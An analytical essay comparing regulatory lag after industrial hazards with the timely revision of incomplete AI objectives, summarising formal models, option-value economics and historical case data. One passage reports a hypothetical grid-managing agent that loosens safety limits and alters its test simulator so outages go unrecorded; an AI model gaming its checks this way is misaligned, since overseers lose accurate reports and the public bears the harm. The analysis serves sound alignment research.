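# Regulatory lag after emerging harms as a precedent for revising incomplete AI objectives

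## What regulatory lag is and how it resembles revising an objective

Regulatory lag is the time from the first credible evidence that a substance or system does harm to the end of the harmful use. Leaded gasoline is a well-known case. For much of the twentieth century, refiners added a lead compound to gasoline because it was a cheap way to stop engine knock, the badly timed burning of fuel that makes an engine rattle and lose power. Oil companies, carmakers and drivers judged the fuel by knock and price, and it did very well on both. Some of the lead from the exhaust ended up in children's blood, but nobody had to consider that harm when making, selling or buying the fuel. Governments added it to the criteria for judging fuel later, after the damage had appeared.

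People who build AI systems follow a similar sequence. They cannot write down everything that people value, so they give a system a goal that covers part of it, watch what goes wrong and revise the goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, recommend something close to this, with designers specifying the goal interactively while the system operates. Whether this is safe depends on how long a revision takes and how much damage builds up in the meantime. Industrial regulation offers about a century of written evidence on both.

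### What an objective leaves out

An incomplete objective is a goal or rule that rewards some of what people value and omits the rest. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's notation, a person cares about L attributes of the world but can specify only J of them to the machine, where J is smaller than L. The machine then optimizes a score that depends only on those J attributes. The score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for everything the person wants, and each missing attribute is an omitted value. For gasoline, the score included knock and price but not children's health. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, a machine that keeps optimizing a fixed incomplete objective eventually leaves the person arbitrarily badly off.

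Designers sometimes leave things out of an objective knowingly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain omissions using the economics of contracts, which are routinely incomplete because drafters make mistakes, because courts cannot enforce some terms, and because thinking through every contingency takes more effort than it seems worth. In their example, a company that ranks posts for its users can measure advertising revenue easily, the quality of engagement and the diversity of content only at some expense, and the well-being of the community hardly at all. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective. They know that community well-being matters but have no measure of it. A known omission calls for a different remedy from an unnoticed one, and the two can take very different lengths of time to correct.

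An older idea in economics, the external cost, covers part of this. It is a cost of making or using something that falls on people outside the transaction, who had no say in it and are not compensated. Under Principle 16 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), national authorities should promote the "internalization" of such costs, taking the approach that the polluter should in principle bear them. One way to do this would be to tax each gram of lead.

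The two ideas differ, however, because an external cost is defined by who bears it, while an omitted value is defined by its absence from the objective in force. A worker who breathes asbestos dust is a party to the bargain and earns a wage for it, yet the bargain may leave out the cancer because the worker has never heard of it. A government, too, can tax a harm only after someone has identified it and put a figure on it. The idea of external cost therefore explains well why a firm has little reason of its own to stop causing harm, but explains less well why a legislature should need thirty years to make it stop.

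### The comparison between lawmakers and designers

Lawmakers relate to firms and markets as designers relate to an AI system. A legislature sets the terms under which firms may make money, and firms search, often ingeniously, for the most profitable options within those terms. When the search damages something the terms left out, the legislature passes a new rule. On this reading, the new rule revises the objective by adding a value it had omitted.

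The comparison has some precedent in theoretical work. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) relates the specification of AI rewards to the principal–agent problem in economics, in which a principal designs incentives for an agent whose actions it can observe only imperfectly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell likewise call the designer a principal, and repeat an earlier suggestion that legal and economic research should help with misaligned AI. Principal–agent models give reasons to expect a gap between what the principal wants and what the agent does, but finding out how many years people take to close such gaps requires historical evidence.

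The comparison is loose in two ways. Regulators oversee many competing firms, whereas a designer may be dealing with a single system. Laws also constrain firms without giving them their goals, while a designer's objective is meant to be the system's goal.

Applying a historical lag to AI also requires accounting for optimization speed, which is how fast the pursuit of a proxy changes the world. If harm builds up at a steady rate, the damage done before correction is that rate multiplied by the lag, so a shorter lag reduces the damage only if the speed has not risen to match. For example, a one-year lag in a process running ten times as fast allows as much damage as a ten-year lag at the original speed.

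### The lags on one timeline

Regulatory lag has three parts. Recognition lag is the time from the early warning (the first credible documented evidence of harm) to general scientific acceptance of the cause. Decision lag then lasts until the first binding restriction that addresses the cause, and implementation lag lasts from that restriction until the harmful use ends. Regulatory lag is followed by recovery lag, which lasts until whatever was damaged has recovered, if it ever does.

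| Year | Event | Lag that ends here |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Manufacturers begin to sell the solvent | – |
| 1960 | A factory doctor reports liver damage among workers (the early warning) | – |
| 1978 | Toxicologists generally accept that the solvent is the cause | Recognition lag: 18 years |
| 1984 | The legislature passes a binding restriction | Decision lag: 6 years |
| 1996 | The last plant stops using the solvent | Implementation lag: 12 years |
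| 2030 | Groundwater near the plants is clean again | Recovery lag: 34 years |

The regulatory lag here is 36 years, from 1960 to 1996. That is less than half of the 80 years between the first sale and clean groundwater, and it leaves out the ten years of exposure before anyone raised an alarm.

Decision lag can also be negative. If the legislature had acted in 1972, while toxicologists were still arguing, the decision lag would have been minus 6 years. But if the last plant had still closed in 1996, the implementation lag would have grown to 24 years and the total would have stayed at 36. An early law shortens the regulatory lag only if it ends the use sooner, and a law with generous exemptions may not.

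The early warning is the least certain date in any such table. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of case histories of hazards, dates the first clear and credible warning to 1898 for asbestos and 1974 for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer. It acknowledges that some may think people missed important clues about CFCs earlier. Historians who agree on every document can still differ by a decade on the lag if they disagree about which warnings were credible.

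Economists often divide a policy delay into stages. In a 1948 proposal for steadying the business cycle, Milton Friedman separated the time between the need for action and the recognition of that need, the time between recognition and action, and the time between action and its effects. He measured from the need itself, which is earlier than the starting point used above, so for the solvent the delay would already have begun by the 1950s. He too allowed for a negative interval if governments could forecast a disturbance accurately, but he thought forecasters' record gave little hope of that.

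Friedman argued that automatic responses beat discretionary ones. When incomes fall, tax receipts fall too, without any official having to notice a slump. The recognition lag is zero because the rules already contain the response. A discretionary measure has to wait until someone sees the problem and acts, and it may take effect so late that it makes the next swing worse. Friedman called much of this analysis conjectural, and he had no trustworthy measurements of the time between action and effect. Even so, the distinction matters for anyone who plans to revise an objective later, because it separates a correction already in place from a promise to make one.

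### The temporal DPSIR framework

The European Environment Agency and many environmental researchers describe environmental problems as a chain of driver, pressure, state, impact and response (DPSIR). For leaded gasoline, the driver is the growth of motoring, the pressure is lead from exhaust pipes, the state is the concentration of lead in air and soil, the impact is the harm to children, and the response is whatever the government does about it. Hocherman, Trop and Ghermandi (2025), in *Time lags in environmental governance*, review the research on delay using a temporal version of the chain, tDPSIR, which adds the length of time between the links. They first tried it in *Introducing a temporal DPSIR tDPSIR framework and its application to marine pollution*, on the European Union's response to plastic bottles in the sea.

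| Interval in tDPSIR | From | To | For the invented solvent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial ecosystem lag | Start of the pressure | Observed impact | 1950–1960, before the regulatory lag begins |
| Response lag | Impact | Response | 1960–1984, recognition and decision lags together |
| Implementation lag | Response | Change in the other links | 1984–1996, for the pressure |
| Feedback lag | Fall in the pressure | Improvement in state and impact | Roughly 1996–2030, the recovery lag |

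Driver lag, the delay between a change in the economy and the resulting change in emissions, has no counterpart in the solvent timeline. Other lags match only roughly. For instance, feedback lag starts when emissions begin to fall, while recovery lag starts when the use has ended.

The framework is useful because it separates nature's delays from society's, which makes it possible to ask whether the first lengthen the second. Hocherman and colleagues argue that they do. When harm is slow to appear, an industry has time to build plants and win customers, and the long interval obscures the link between cause and effect, leaving more room for doubt. They point out that long response lags occur even where no expensive infrastructure stands in the way, and that the problems they reviewed all involve ecosystems that change very slowly. This is plausible, but the evidence leans heavily on one subject.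 Of the 101 publications they reviewed, over 40% concern climate change, while mercury, plastics and PFAS (the persistent chemicals in many nonstick and stain-resistant products) get one or two each. The review also leaves the analysis of implementation lags to later work.

### Damage that outlasts the correction

A legacy stock is the quantity of a harmful substance still in buildings, soil, water or bodies after its use has ended. According to modeling that Hocherman and colleagues cite, about 60% of the mercury now settling out of the atmosphere is old pollution that land and sea have released again, and the effect would last for centuries even if all new emissions stopped. A second modeling study in their review finds that each five-year delay in cutting emissions makes the cut 14% less effective, because the stock keeps growing. Both figures come from models, and nobody will be able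 to check the prediction about centuries. But it is hard to dispute that a longer regulatory lag leaves a larger stock, and so tends to lengthen the recovery lag.

Sometimes waiting for the stock to drain away is not enough, because the system has settled into a new stable state and stays there after the original conditions return. Ecologists call this hysteresis. Countries around the Baltic Sea have reduced the nutrients they release into it, but the sea has recovered slowly because processes in the water now sustain the damaged state on their own.

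Irreversible harm is damage that no later correction can undo for the people who suffered it, at least not within a human lifetime. Skin cancer caused by ozone loss counts as irreversible even if the ozone layer later recovers. In 2001 the European Environment Agency expected ozone loss to cause thousands of extra skin cancers over the following fifty years. It also expected many thousands of European deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos dust. It described such cases as "pipelines" of consequences, in which disease appears decades after exposure. Even a ban passed on the day of the first diagnosis would come too late for everyone already exposed.

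### Acting before the evidence is complete

The precautionary principle is the usual answer to pipelines of this kind. Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This version is milder than the principle's reputation suggests, because it covers only grave threats and cost-effective measures, states are to apply it according to their capabilities, and it does not require them to ban anything.

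The precautionary principle allows a negative decision lag, which Hocherman and colleagues describe as a "shift-left": regulators respond to the pressure without waiting for the impact. The principle helps much less when regulators don't know that a harm is possible. They can act on a disputed warning, but before any warning exists they have little to act on beyond general features of a substance, such as how long it persists. In a later volume, the European Environment Agency considers the principle most relevant where knowledge is small relative to ignorance, and names emerging technologies as an example, but these are also the cases where regulators have the least idea what to restrict.

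Critics say the principle is vague and that holding back a useful product also does harm. Their objections have some merit, since money spent preventing a harm that turns out not to exist can't be recovered, just as damage from a real harm may be irreversible. Economists have modeled this choice between waiting and acting in climate policy for years, and their results depend on what they assume about adaptation and tipping points.

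But the ordinary way of weighing costs also has a bias, which favors inaction. As the European Environment Agency observes, the costs of prevention are usually tangible, short-term and easy to assign to somebody, while the costs of doing nothing are diffuse and come later. Discounting, the practice of counting future money as worth less than present money, adds to this bias. At 5% a year, a harm that would cost $1 million in fifty years counts as about $87,000 today.

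How precautionary a regulatory system is depends largely on who has to produce the evidence. The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, requires manufacturers and importers to supply information on a chemical before it may enter the market. Following the philosopher Daniel Steel, Hocherman and colleagues contrast REACH with the United States' Toxic Substances Control Act as it stood before Congress amended it in 2016. Under that version, firms could sell a chemical without safety testing, and regulators stepped in only if evidence of risk arose. Steel objects that this rewarded manufacturers for not looking for harm. Some PFAS manufacturers did look, but the early evidence of harm stayed out of public view. A plan to release AI systems with incomplete objectives and revise them as failures appear resembles the pre-2016 American approach. It depends on somebody finding and reporting the failures,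 and the developer, who is usually best placed to find them, also has to pay for the correction.

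## A formal model of revising an incomplete objective

Releasing a system with an incomplete objective and revising it later works only if the revisions come soon enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell calculate how soon from the speed of optimization and the time between revisions. Their guarantee holds only under certain conditions, most of which historians can check.

### The model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell represent a state of the world, s, as a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that a person cares about. The person's utility, U(s), rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so every possible state must satisfy the constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Once the world reaches that limit, nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

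The person can change the world only through a machine called the robot. She gives it a proxy utility that depends on J of the L attributes, and the robot then moves the world gradually through possible states, increasing the proxy toward its maximum. She knows nothing else about how it will behave.

In the example of a company that ranks posts, ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being compete for users' limited attention, so the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Utility is the sum of the four attributes. When the robot pursues only revenue and engagement quality, utility rises at first, levels off and then drops below its starting point. The same happens with each of the other five pairs the designers might have picked.

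### When a fixed proxy ends badly

If the robot ever settles in one state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could still reduce that attribute to raise its proxy score. This is not necessarily disastrous, since some attributes are still at an acceptable level at their minimum. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the outcome is disastrous.

The theorem concerns the set of states that are possible (C(s) ≤ 0) and have utility of at least u (U(s) ≥ u). Suppose this set is compact (closed and bounded) for every u. Then for any u, however low, any continuous proxy that rises with each of its J attributes, and any omitted attribute, there is a threshold such that, if the omitted attribute's floor lies below it, optimizing the proxy eventually brings utility down to u or lower. The converse also holds, so compactness for every u is both necessary and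 sufficient for every incomplete proxy to have this property.

Compactness means roughly that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Suppose utility is A + B, where A and B are two attributes, and e^A + e^B can be at most 100. A can never reach the natural logarithm of 100, just over 4.605, but a robot that uses A as its proxy for utility can always get a little closer by giving up more B. Raising A from 4.600 to 4.605 requires giving up more than three units of B, and further gains, though smaller, require giving up still more. Utility therefore falls without limit as the robot keeps raising A.

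Real attributes usually have a lower limit. For example, a fishery can't have fewer than zero fish. The theorem still applies to any given level of loss if that limit is low enough, and it holds whatever method the robot uses to optimize.

### Revising in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person step in at regular intervals of length δ. Each time, she looks at everything that has happened to the state so far and then either keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off.

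This alone guarantees nothing, because a robot could destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. In the worst case, the person's best option is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, one that lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for the attributes in the proxy.

They also need a measure of how much each attribute currently matters. The sensitivity of attribute i is (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ), or how much utility the person would gain if the robot used the next unit of scarce resources on i. According to Theorem 3, the person should put the J most sensitive attributes in the proxy and treat the others as fixed at their present values. Then, within some neighborhood of the current state, any state that the efficient robot can reach and that scores higher on the proxy is also better for the person.

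Proposition 4 brings in time. If the robot moves at a speed below ε, it travels less than εδ between revisions. As long as the ball of radius εδ around the current state fits inside the neighborhood, every round leaves the person better off. Writing r for the radius of the largest ball that fits, the condition is roughly

εδ < r.

The guarantee holds until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive. It covers only the direction of change, so the improvement in any round could be tiny.

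Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, even if the objective is never revised. They acknowledge that such a robot is hard to build, because it would have to protect a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. They prove that combining this safeguard with revision makes the world converge on the best possible state.

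### An illustration with two attributes

This example uses invented numbers to show how the condition works. A and B lie on a circle of radius 10, so A² + B² = 100. Utility is A + B, and the proxy contains only A. The angle θ gives the position on the circle, with A = 10 sin θ and B = 10 cos θ. The robot starts at 20 degrees, where B is plentiful and A is scarce, and moves toward 90 degrees, where A is highest.

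| Angle | A | B | Utility | Years at 1° a year | Years at 10° a year | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 3.4 | 9.4 | 12.8 | 0 | 0 | Start |
| 45° | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 | 25 | 2.5 | Gains stop; revision is due |
| 70° | 9.4 | 3.4 | 12.8 | 50 | 5 | All gains are gone; net loss begins |
| 72.5° | 9.5 | 3.0 | 12.5 | 52.5 | 5.25 | B reaches 3 |
| 80° | 9.8 | 1.7 | 11.6 | 60 | 6 | |
| 90° | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 70 | 7 | The robot has no more A to gain |

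A is the right proxy at the start because its sensitivity, 1/(2A), is greater than B's as long as A is smaller than B. After 45 degrees, A is larger than B, so B becomes the more sensitive attribute and an attentive overseer would change the objective.

One degree of arc is about 0.17 units long, so ε is 0.17 units a year at the slow speed. The point where all the gains are gone lies 8.5 units from the start in a straight line, so r is 8.5. By Proposition 4, any revision interval up to about 48 years then guarantees that the first round ends in a gain, though the gain is already shrinking after 25 years. The limit is slightly under 50 years because the robot follows the arc, which is longer than the straight line. At the fast speed the limit is under 5 years. An overseer on a 25-year schedule would find that the robot had run out of A to gain 18 years earlier.

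In this version, revising late is worse than revising on time, but the error can be repaired. Even at 90 degrees, the overseer can tell the robot to pursue B, and it will travel back to 45 degrees.

Now suppose that B can't recover once it has fallen below 3. A revision at 70 degrees can still restore utility to 14.1. A revision at 80 degrees is too late, because B is stuck at 1.7 and the constraint limits A to 9.8. Utility stays at 11.6 permanently, which is 2.5 below what was possible and 1.2 below where it started. This is true even if the new objective is perfect, because the states that score highest under it can no longer be reached.

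An overseer who waits for proof that people are worse off than at the start has only two and a half years at the slow speed, and three months at the fast one, to act before the loss becomes irreversible. The circle also understates the harm the robot could do, because utility on it can't fall below 10, whereas under the conditions of Theorem 2 it could fall much further.

### What the guarantee assumes

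Historians can test four of the assumptions behind Proposition 4.

- The overseer sees the omitted attributes. In the model she observes the entire state at every interval, including whatever the proxy leaves out.
- The overseer can revise the objective at every interval. A legislature that meets every year but needs thirty years to agree on a rule has, in effect, a δ of thirty years.
- Nobody resists the revision. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require that the robot not hinder the person's ability to change its objective. For a firm, this would rule out lobbying and lawsuits.
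- The robot wastes nothing. It damages an omitted attribute only when the damage improves the proxy, and never through carelessness.

The first of these is stronger than it looks, because to choose the J most sensitive attributes, the overseer has to know all L of them and how much each one currently matters. She is limited by how many she can write into the objective, so the guarantee covers known omissions, such as the community well-being that the company can't measure well, but not omissions that nobody has noticed. If the omitted attribute is a disease that no doctor has yet connected with the product, the overseer can keep revising the objective without ever adding it.

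### Objectives that nobody revises

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* deals with the opposite case, in which designers fix the objective before the system learns about its environment and never change it. The objective is consequentialist: it scores outcomes and ignores how the system brought them about. The paper examines how much information about people's preferences such an objective would have to contain to be safe.

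The answer depends on two baselines. A system that acts at random achieves nothing useful, but it also lacks the competence to do much harm. A highly capable system with an arbitrary goal is far worse, because it rearranges the world to suit that goal. An outcome counts as catastrophic if its expected value falls below a threshold somewhere between the two. Under the paper's assumptions, the number of bits that a safe objective must contain is at least

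(1/p) × D.

Here p is the best chance a capable system has of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures the gap between the safety threshold and the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal, and it grows roughly with the information needed to specify one safe outcome. The factor 1/p is the number of safe outcomes the objective has to cover, since any one of them may be unattainable. For an agent that maintains a company's software, the paper suggests that specifying one safe outcome would take terabytes, and that the objective would have to cover perhaps millions or billions of them.

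These figures are guesses, and the bound is very sensitive to them. If the safety threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary goal scores about 0.001, and p is one in a million, the formula gives about four million bits, or half a megabyte, which designers could easily supply. The formula is only a lower bound, so the real requirement could be much larger, but whether it is "prohibitive" depends on inputs that nobody has measured. The main theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, which is unrealistic for a system that generalizes. A second version relaxes this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but the paper argues that grouping helps little if similar outcomes are about equally attainable.

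The paper's main example is closer to industrial regulation. A software agent runs an electricity grid and is scored on how few outages occur and whether its code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. It records few outages until a catastrophic blackout occurs. Designers could rule out this trick once they knew about it, but they could not list every such trick in advance.

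That is an argument for revising objectives, and the paper names continual updating as a promising approach, but it leaves open when updating would avert a catastrophe. It does prove that, under a mild condition, however little information the proxy contains, some proxy and some limited degree of optimization will together do better than acting at random. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law. Limiting how hard a system optimizes differs slightly from limiting its speed ε, but either one gives people more room for error.

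### The value of keeping options open

Nothing is irreversible in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, because the robot can raise an attribute again whenever the constraint allows it. The threshold at B = 3 in the illustration is an addition to their model. Economists have studied irreversible choices for half a century, mostly using land and pollution as examples.

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that keeping options open has extra value if people expect to learn more later. Claude Henry made a similar argument the same year. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gives a simple version. A planner decides now whether to develop a piece of land or preserve it. By the next period, she will know what each use is worth. She can still develop preserved land then, but she can't undo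 development.

Suppose that in the next period developed land will be worth 6, while preserved land will be worth either 10 or 0, with equal chances. A planner who works with averages compares 6 with 5, so she sees no future benefit in having waited. But a planner who waits for the answer can preserve the land if it turns out to be worth 10 and develop it otherwise, which is worth 8 on average. The difference of 2 is the option value. In general it is

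E[max{preserve, develop}] − max{E[preserve], E[develop]},

where E stands for the average over what the planner might learn. This is never negative, and it doesn't depend on any dislike of risk. An overseer who isn't sure how much B matters therefore has a reason to stop the robot before B falls to 3, even if her best estimate favors carrying on.

*Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time, whether or not anybody develops the land. That assumption matters for new technologies because people learn about many products mainly by using them. If the harm shows up only in those who have been exposed, a planner who waits without permitting any exposure may learn very little. The planner would learn more from a small trial than from a pause, provided that the trial is reversible.

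### Regulation has sunk costs too

The same reasoning can favor delaying a regulation, since utilities can't recover the cost of scrubbers if the pollutant proves harmless. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, weighs this sunk cost against irreversible damage in a numerical example. A policy would end emissions of 300,000 tons a year at a one-off cost of $2 billion. Each ton in the environment currently does $20 of damage a year. In ten years, people will learn whether each ton will do $10 or $30 of damage a year from then on, with equal chances.

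Acting immediately has a net benefit of $0.5 billion, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But waiting ten years and then acting only if the damage proves high is slightly better. The result depends on how long the pollutant lasts and how uncertain the damage is.

| Damage per ton per year after ten years | Pollutant decays at 2% a year | Pollutant decays at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| $10 or $30 | Waiting is better by $0.087 billion | Acting now is better by $0.162 billion |
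| $0 or $40 | Waiting is better by $0.506 billion | Waiting is better by $0.341 billion |

Half of the pollutant is gone after about 35 years at the faster decay rate and about 69 years at the slower one. Greater persistence shifts the balance toward acting now, which is consistent with the argument from irreversible damage. Greater uncertainty shifts it back toward waiting, even though the average damage is the same. Pindyck attributes this to the regret of having paid for a policy that good news would have made unnecessary.

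Charles Kolstad found a similar tension in a three-period model, as Pindyck (1998) reports in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*. When the pollutant is permanent and regulation has no sunk cost, faster learning means society should emit less at the start. When part of the cost of regulation is sunk, uncertainty can raise or lower early emissions.

Fisher proves that the same formula gives the value of preserving land and the value of postponing an investment in a factory, which helps show why option value can support either side. A regulator who holds back a new chemical and a regulator who holds back a ban both give up immediate benefits to keep an option. Which option is worth more depends on which mistake is harder to undo.

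Two features of Pindyck's example favor waiting. Damage rises in proportion to the stock of pollutant, so there is no threshold like B = 3 beyond which recovery is impossible. The policy also costs $2 billion whether the government adopts it now or in ten years, although in practice an industry that grows in the meantime may have far more equipment to replace.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that people can easily control a technology in its early stages but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow". In terms of εδ < r, the overseer can't see the omitted attribute at first, and δ has grown by the time she can.

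Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), object that many writers cite the dilemma but few engage with the rest of Collingridge's work. Much of it concerns why technologies become entrenched and how to keep them corrigible, meaning easy to correct. Collingridge associated inflexibility with long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on special infrastructure. He called the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision its "control cost". When nobody knows this cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because less is lost if they turn out to be wrong. He also recommended keeping several technical options available, even if that means losing economies of scale.

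People, as well as equipment, can block correction. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a later restatement of the dilemma, attributes the loss of control to groups that form around a technology and have an interest in its continuing. Collingridge worried about fields in which a few experts dominate research. Genus and Stirling call this the "Kehoe" problem, after the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings set a mistaken limit for safe exposure. If either obstacle exists, the overseer doesn't meet the conditions of Proposition 4, however short her official revision interval is.

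Critics find the split between early and late too simple, since people can also steer a technology during its development. This is a fair objection to treating the dilemma as a law, because knowledge and entrenchment both grow gradually. There may be a period when people know enough to act and the technology is not yet too entrenched to change.

Whether such a period exists in a given case depends on numbers that can't be derived from theory. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove what follows if εδ is small enough, but they don't estimate ε or δ for any real system. Historians can estimate δ in years from dated documents, and comparative studies of past hazards have done so. Estimating ε is harder. For leaded gasoline, someone could count the tons of lead burned each year, but to use the condition they would also need to express r in tons, as the amount of lead at which knock and price stop being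 a good guide to what people want from fuel. An overseer may not find out what that amount is until more than that has been burned.

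## Comparative studies of how long correction took

Estimates of how long it takes to correct a hazard range from about a decade to about a century. Hazards differ, but much of that range arises because researchers start and stop counting at different events.

### Counting scientific papers

Halden's *Epistemology of Contaminants of Emerging Concern and Literature Meta-analysis* gives one of the shorter estimates, based on counts of scientific publications. He studied twelve contaminants, including the insecticide DDT, the gasoline additive MTBE, the antibacterial triclosan and microplastics. In early 2014 he searched a chemistry database for publications on each, found more than 143,000 in all, and plotted the number per year from 1950 to 2013. He used the number of papers as a proxy for concern, which he couldn't measure directly.

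Halden dates the start of concern to when the number of papers breaks away from its usual level, with increases in at least four of five consecutive annual changes and an average rise of at least 17% a year. He dates the peak to the year with the most papers. Concern had peaked for ten of the twelve contaminants by 2013, and the rise took 14.1 years on average (standard deviation 3.6). He could measure the decline to a lower level for only three contaminants, and it took 14.5 years on average (standard deviation 4.5).

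These figures measure scientists' attention, which doesn't always change when regulation does. The number of papers on DDT peaked in 1972, the year the United States banned it. But for NDMA, a carcinogen that forms when utilities disinfect drinking water, Halden found no apparent link between the number of papers and the dates of new rules. He considered only American rules, and he describes the twelve contaminants as a convenience sample.

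Halden's 14-year average covers only the part of the delay from when researchers take up a problem to when their interest peaks, so it also excludes any earlier years when nobody was studying the problem. Scientists overlooked triclocarban, another antibacterial, as a pollutant for almost half a century, until chemists introduced a simple way to detect it in 2004.

Regulators might shorten this part of the delay if they noticed the first paper on a contaminant instead of the hundredth. Hartmann and colleagues built a filter for this purpose in *Use of literature mining for early identification of emerging contaminants* (2019). They cite Halden for a delay of about 15 years after the first study. That isn't quite what he measured, since the first paper may appear long before the number of papers starts to rise quickly.

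Their filter searches a large database for papers on contaminants in fresh water and keeps those with a combination of words in the title or abstract that suggests a first detection, such as "new" and "detect" in one sentence. It reduced 22,570 papers from 2016 to August 2018 to 3,650. The researchers checked these by hand and found 359 reports of a first detection, 173 of them chemical and 186 microbial.

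Hartmann and colleagues report that the filter catches 84.5% of all first detections, but their formula adds percentages from two groups of very different sizes. They found 32 first detections in a sample of 1,750 papers from an earlier period that the filter had rejected. The filter caught 359 first detections in 2016–2018. If it missed papers at the same rate as in the earlier period, it missed about 346, which means it caught only about 51%. However, all 32 missed papers in the sample were reports of microbes, and an extended version of the filter catches 29 of them.

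Hartmann and colleagues also tested the filter on past cases. For PFOA, one of the PFAS chemicals, it missed papers from 2001 and 2002 because their titles and abstracts didn't claim a first detection, but it caught one from 2004, eight years before the company using PFOA in the Netherlands replaced it. For Legionnaires' disease, the filter would have pointed to industrial wastewater plants as a source of infection five years sooner. They acknowledge that an early signal doesn't guarantee regulation. The filter also can't find unpublished evidence, which limits its use when the early evidence is in a company's files.

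### Case histories and the dates taken from them

The largest collection of case histories is *Late lessons from early warnings*, which the European Environment Agency published in two volumes. The 2001 volume covers fourteen hazards, beginning with the first reports of radiation injuries in 1896. It invites readers to judge whether officials could have acted on the early warnings sooner and at a lower overall cost to society. The 2013 volume adds newer cases, such as the effects of insecticides on honeybees, and technologies whose risks are still uncertain, such as nanotechnology.

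Most of the cases are what the agency calls "false negatives", in which early warnings existed but nobody took preventive action. According to a summary by PreventionWeb, a website on disaster risk, some companies ignored or hid evidence, and some scientists downplayed risks, at times under pressure. Five of the cases show the benefits of a quick response. PreventionWeb also warns that people now adopt technologies faster and more widely, so risks may spread before society can understand them. In the formal model, this corresponds to a higher ε, so a delay that was once tolerable may no longer be.

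Case histories are good evidence of the order of events but weak evidence of how often each kind of delay occurs. UN DESA, the United Nations' department for economic and social affairs, compared dates for nine hazards in its *Global Sustainable Development Report 2015*. Staff of the UN Environment Programme compiled the dates with David Gee, who also wrote for *Late lessons*. They drew largely on its two volumes, so the comparison is not an independent check on *Late lessons*.

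UN DESA divides each history into three phases. The science phase runs from the early warning to scientific confidence in the cause. The policy phase runs from effective action in one country to regional and then global action. The impact phase lasts until the harm is very low. Hocherman and colleagues cite the figures but mention only the first two phases. Their totals run from the early warning to global action, such as 13 years for the ozone layer and 55 to 58 years for DDT, mercury and PCBs (a family of industrial chemicals).

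The notes to the UN comparison give these dates for seven of the nine hazards:

| Hazard | Early warning | Confidence in the cause | First national action listed | Global action | Years from warning to global action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | 1974 | 1976 | 1978 | 1987 | 13 |
| Acid rain | 1968 | 1972 | – | 1985 | 17 |
| DDT | 1949 | 1962 | 1970 | 2004 | 55 |
| Mercury | 1957 | 1968 | 2004 | 2013 | 56 |
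| PCBs | 1937 | 1969 | 1972 | 1995 | 58 |
| Smoking | 1939 | 1953 | 1965 | 2003 | 64 |
| Asbestos | 1906 | 1930 | 1970 | 2004 | 98 |

The science and policy phases don't add up to the totals, because neither includes the decision lag. That lag was 3 years for PCBs but 36 of the 56 years for mercury.

The stage that accounted for most of the delay varied from case to case. With PCBs, scientists took 32 years to become confident of the cause. With asbestos and mercury, the longest wait was for a national government to act. With ozone loss, smoking and DDT, most of the time passed between the first country acting and the rest of the world following. Speeding up the science would therefore have helped much more in some cases than in others.

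Several of the dates are open to dispute. The early warning for mercury concerns poisoned fish in Japan's Minamata Bay, but the first national action listed came from a British food agency almost half a century later. The first action listed for smoking is a British ban on television advertisements, which left cigarettes on sale. UN DESA dates the first credible warning about climate change to 1897 in its text but starts from 1987 in its notes, so the lag to the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 is either 100 years or 10.

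The table also understates the full regulatory lag for ozone loss and asbestos because it counts only the years up to global action. The 13 years for ozone loss run until governments signed the Montreal Protocol, but factories still had to stop making the chemicals. The global action on asbestos in 2004 covered five types that, according to UN DESA, make up about 10% of the total.

Yet a global end point can overstate the delay for people in a country that acts early. The UN notes record that contamination of Swedish breast milk fell 84% between 1972 and 1992, after Sweden had banned DDT in agriculture. Most of that fall came more than a decade before the treaty that the UN uses as its end point.

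### How the end points change the answer

DDT appears in both Halden's study and the UN comparison, so it shows how much the choice of dates matters.

| Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1961: papers on DDT begin to multiply | 1972: papers peak | 11 |
| 1949: a paper in a public health journal describes possible hazards | 1970: Sweden bans DDT in agriculture | 21 |
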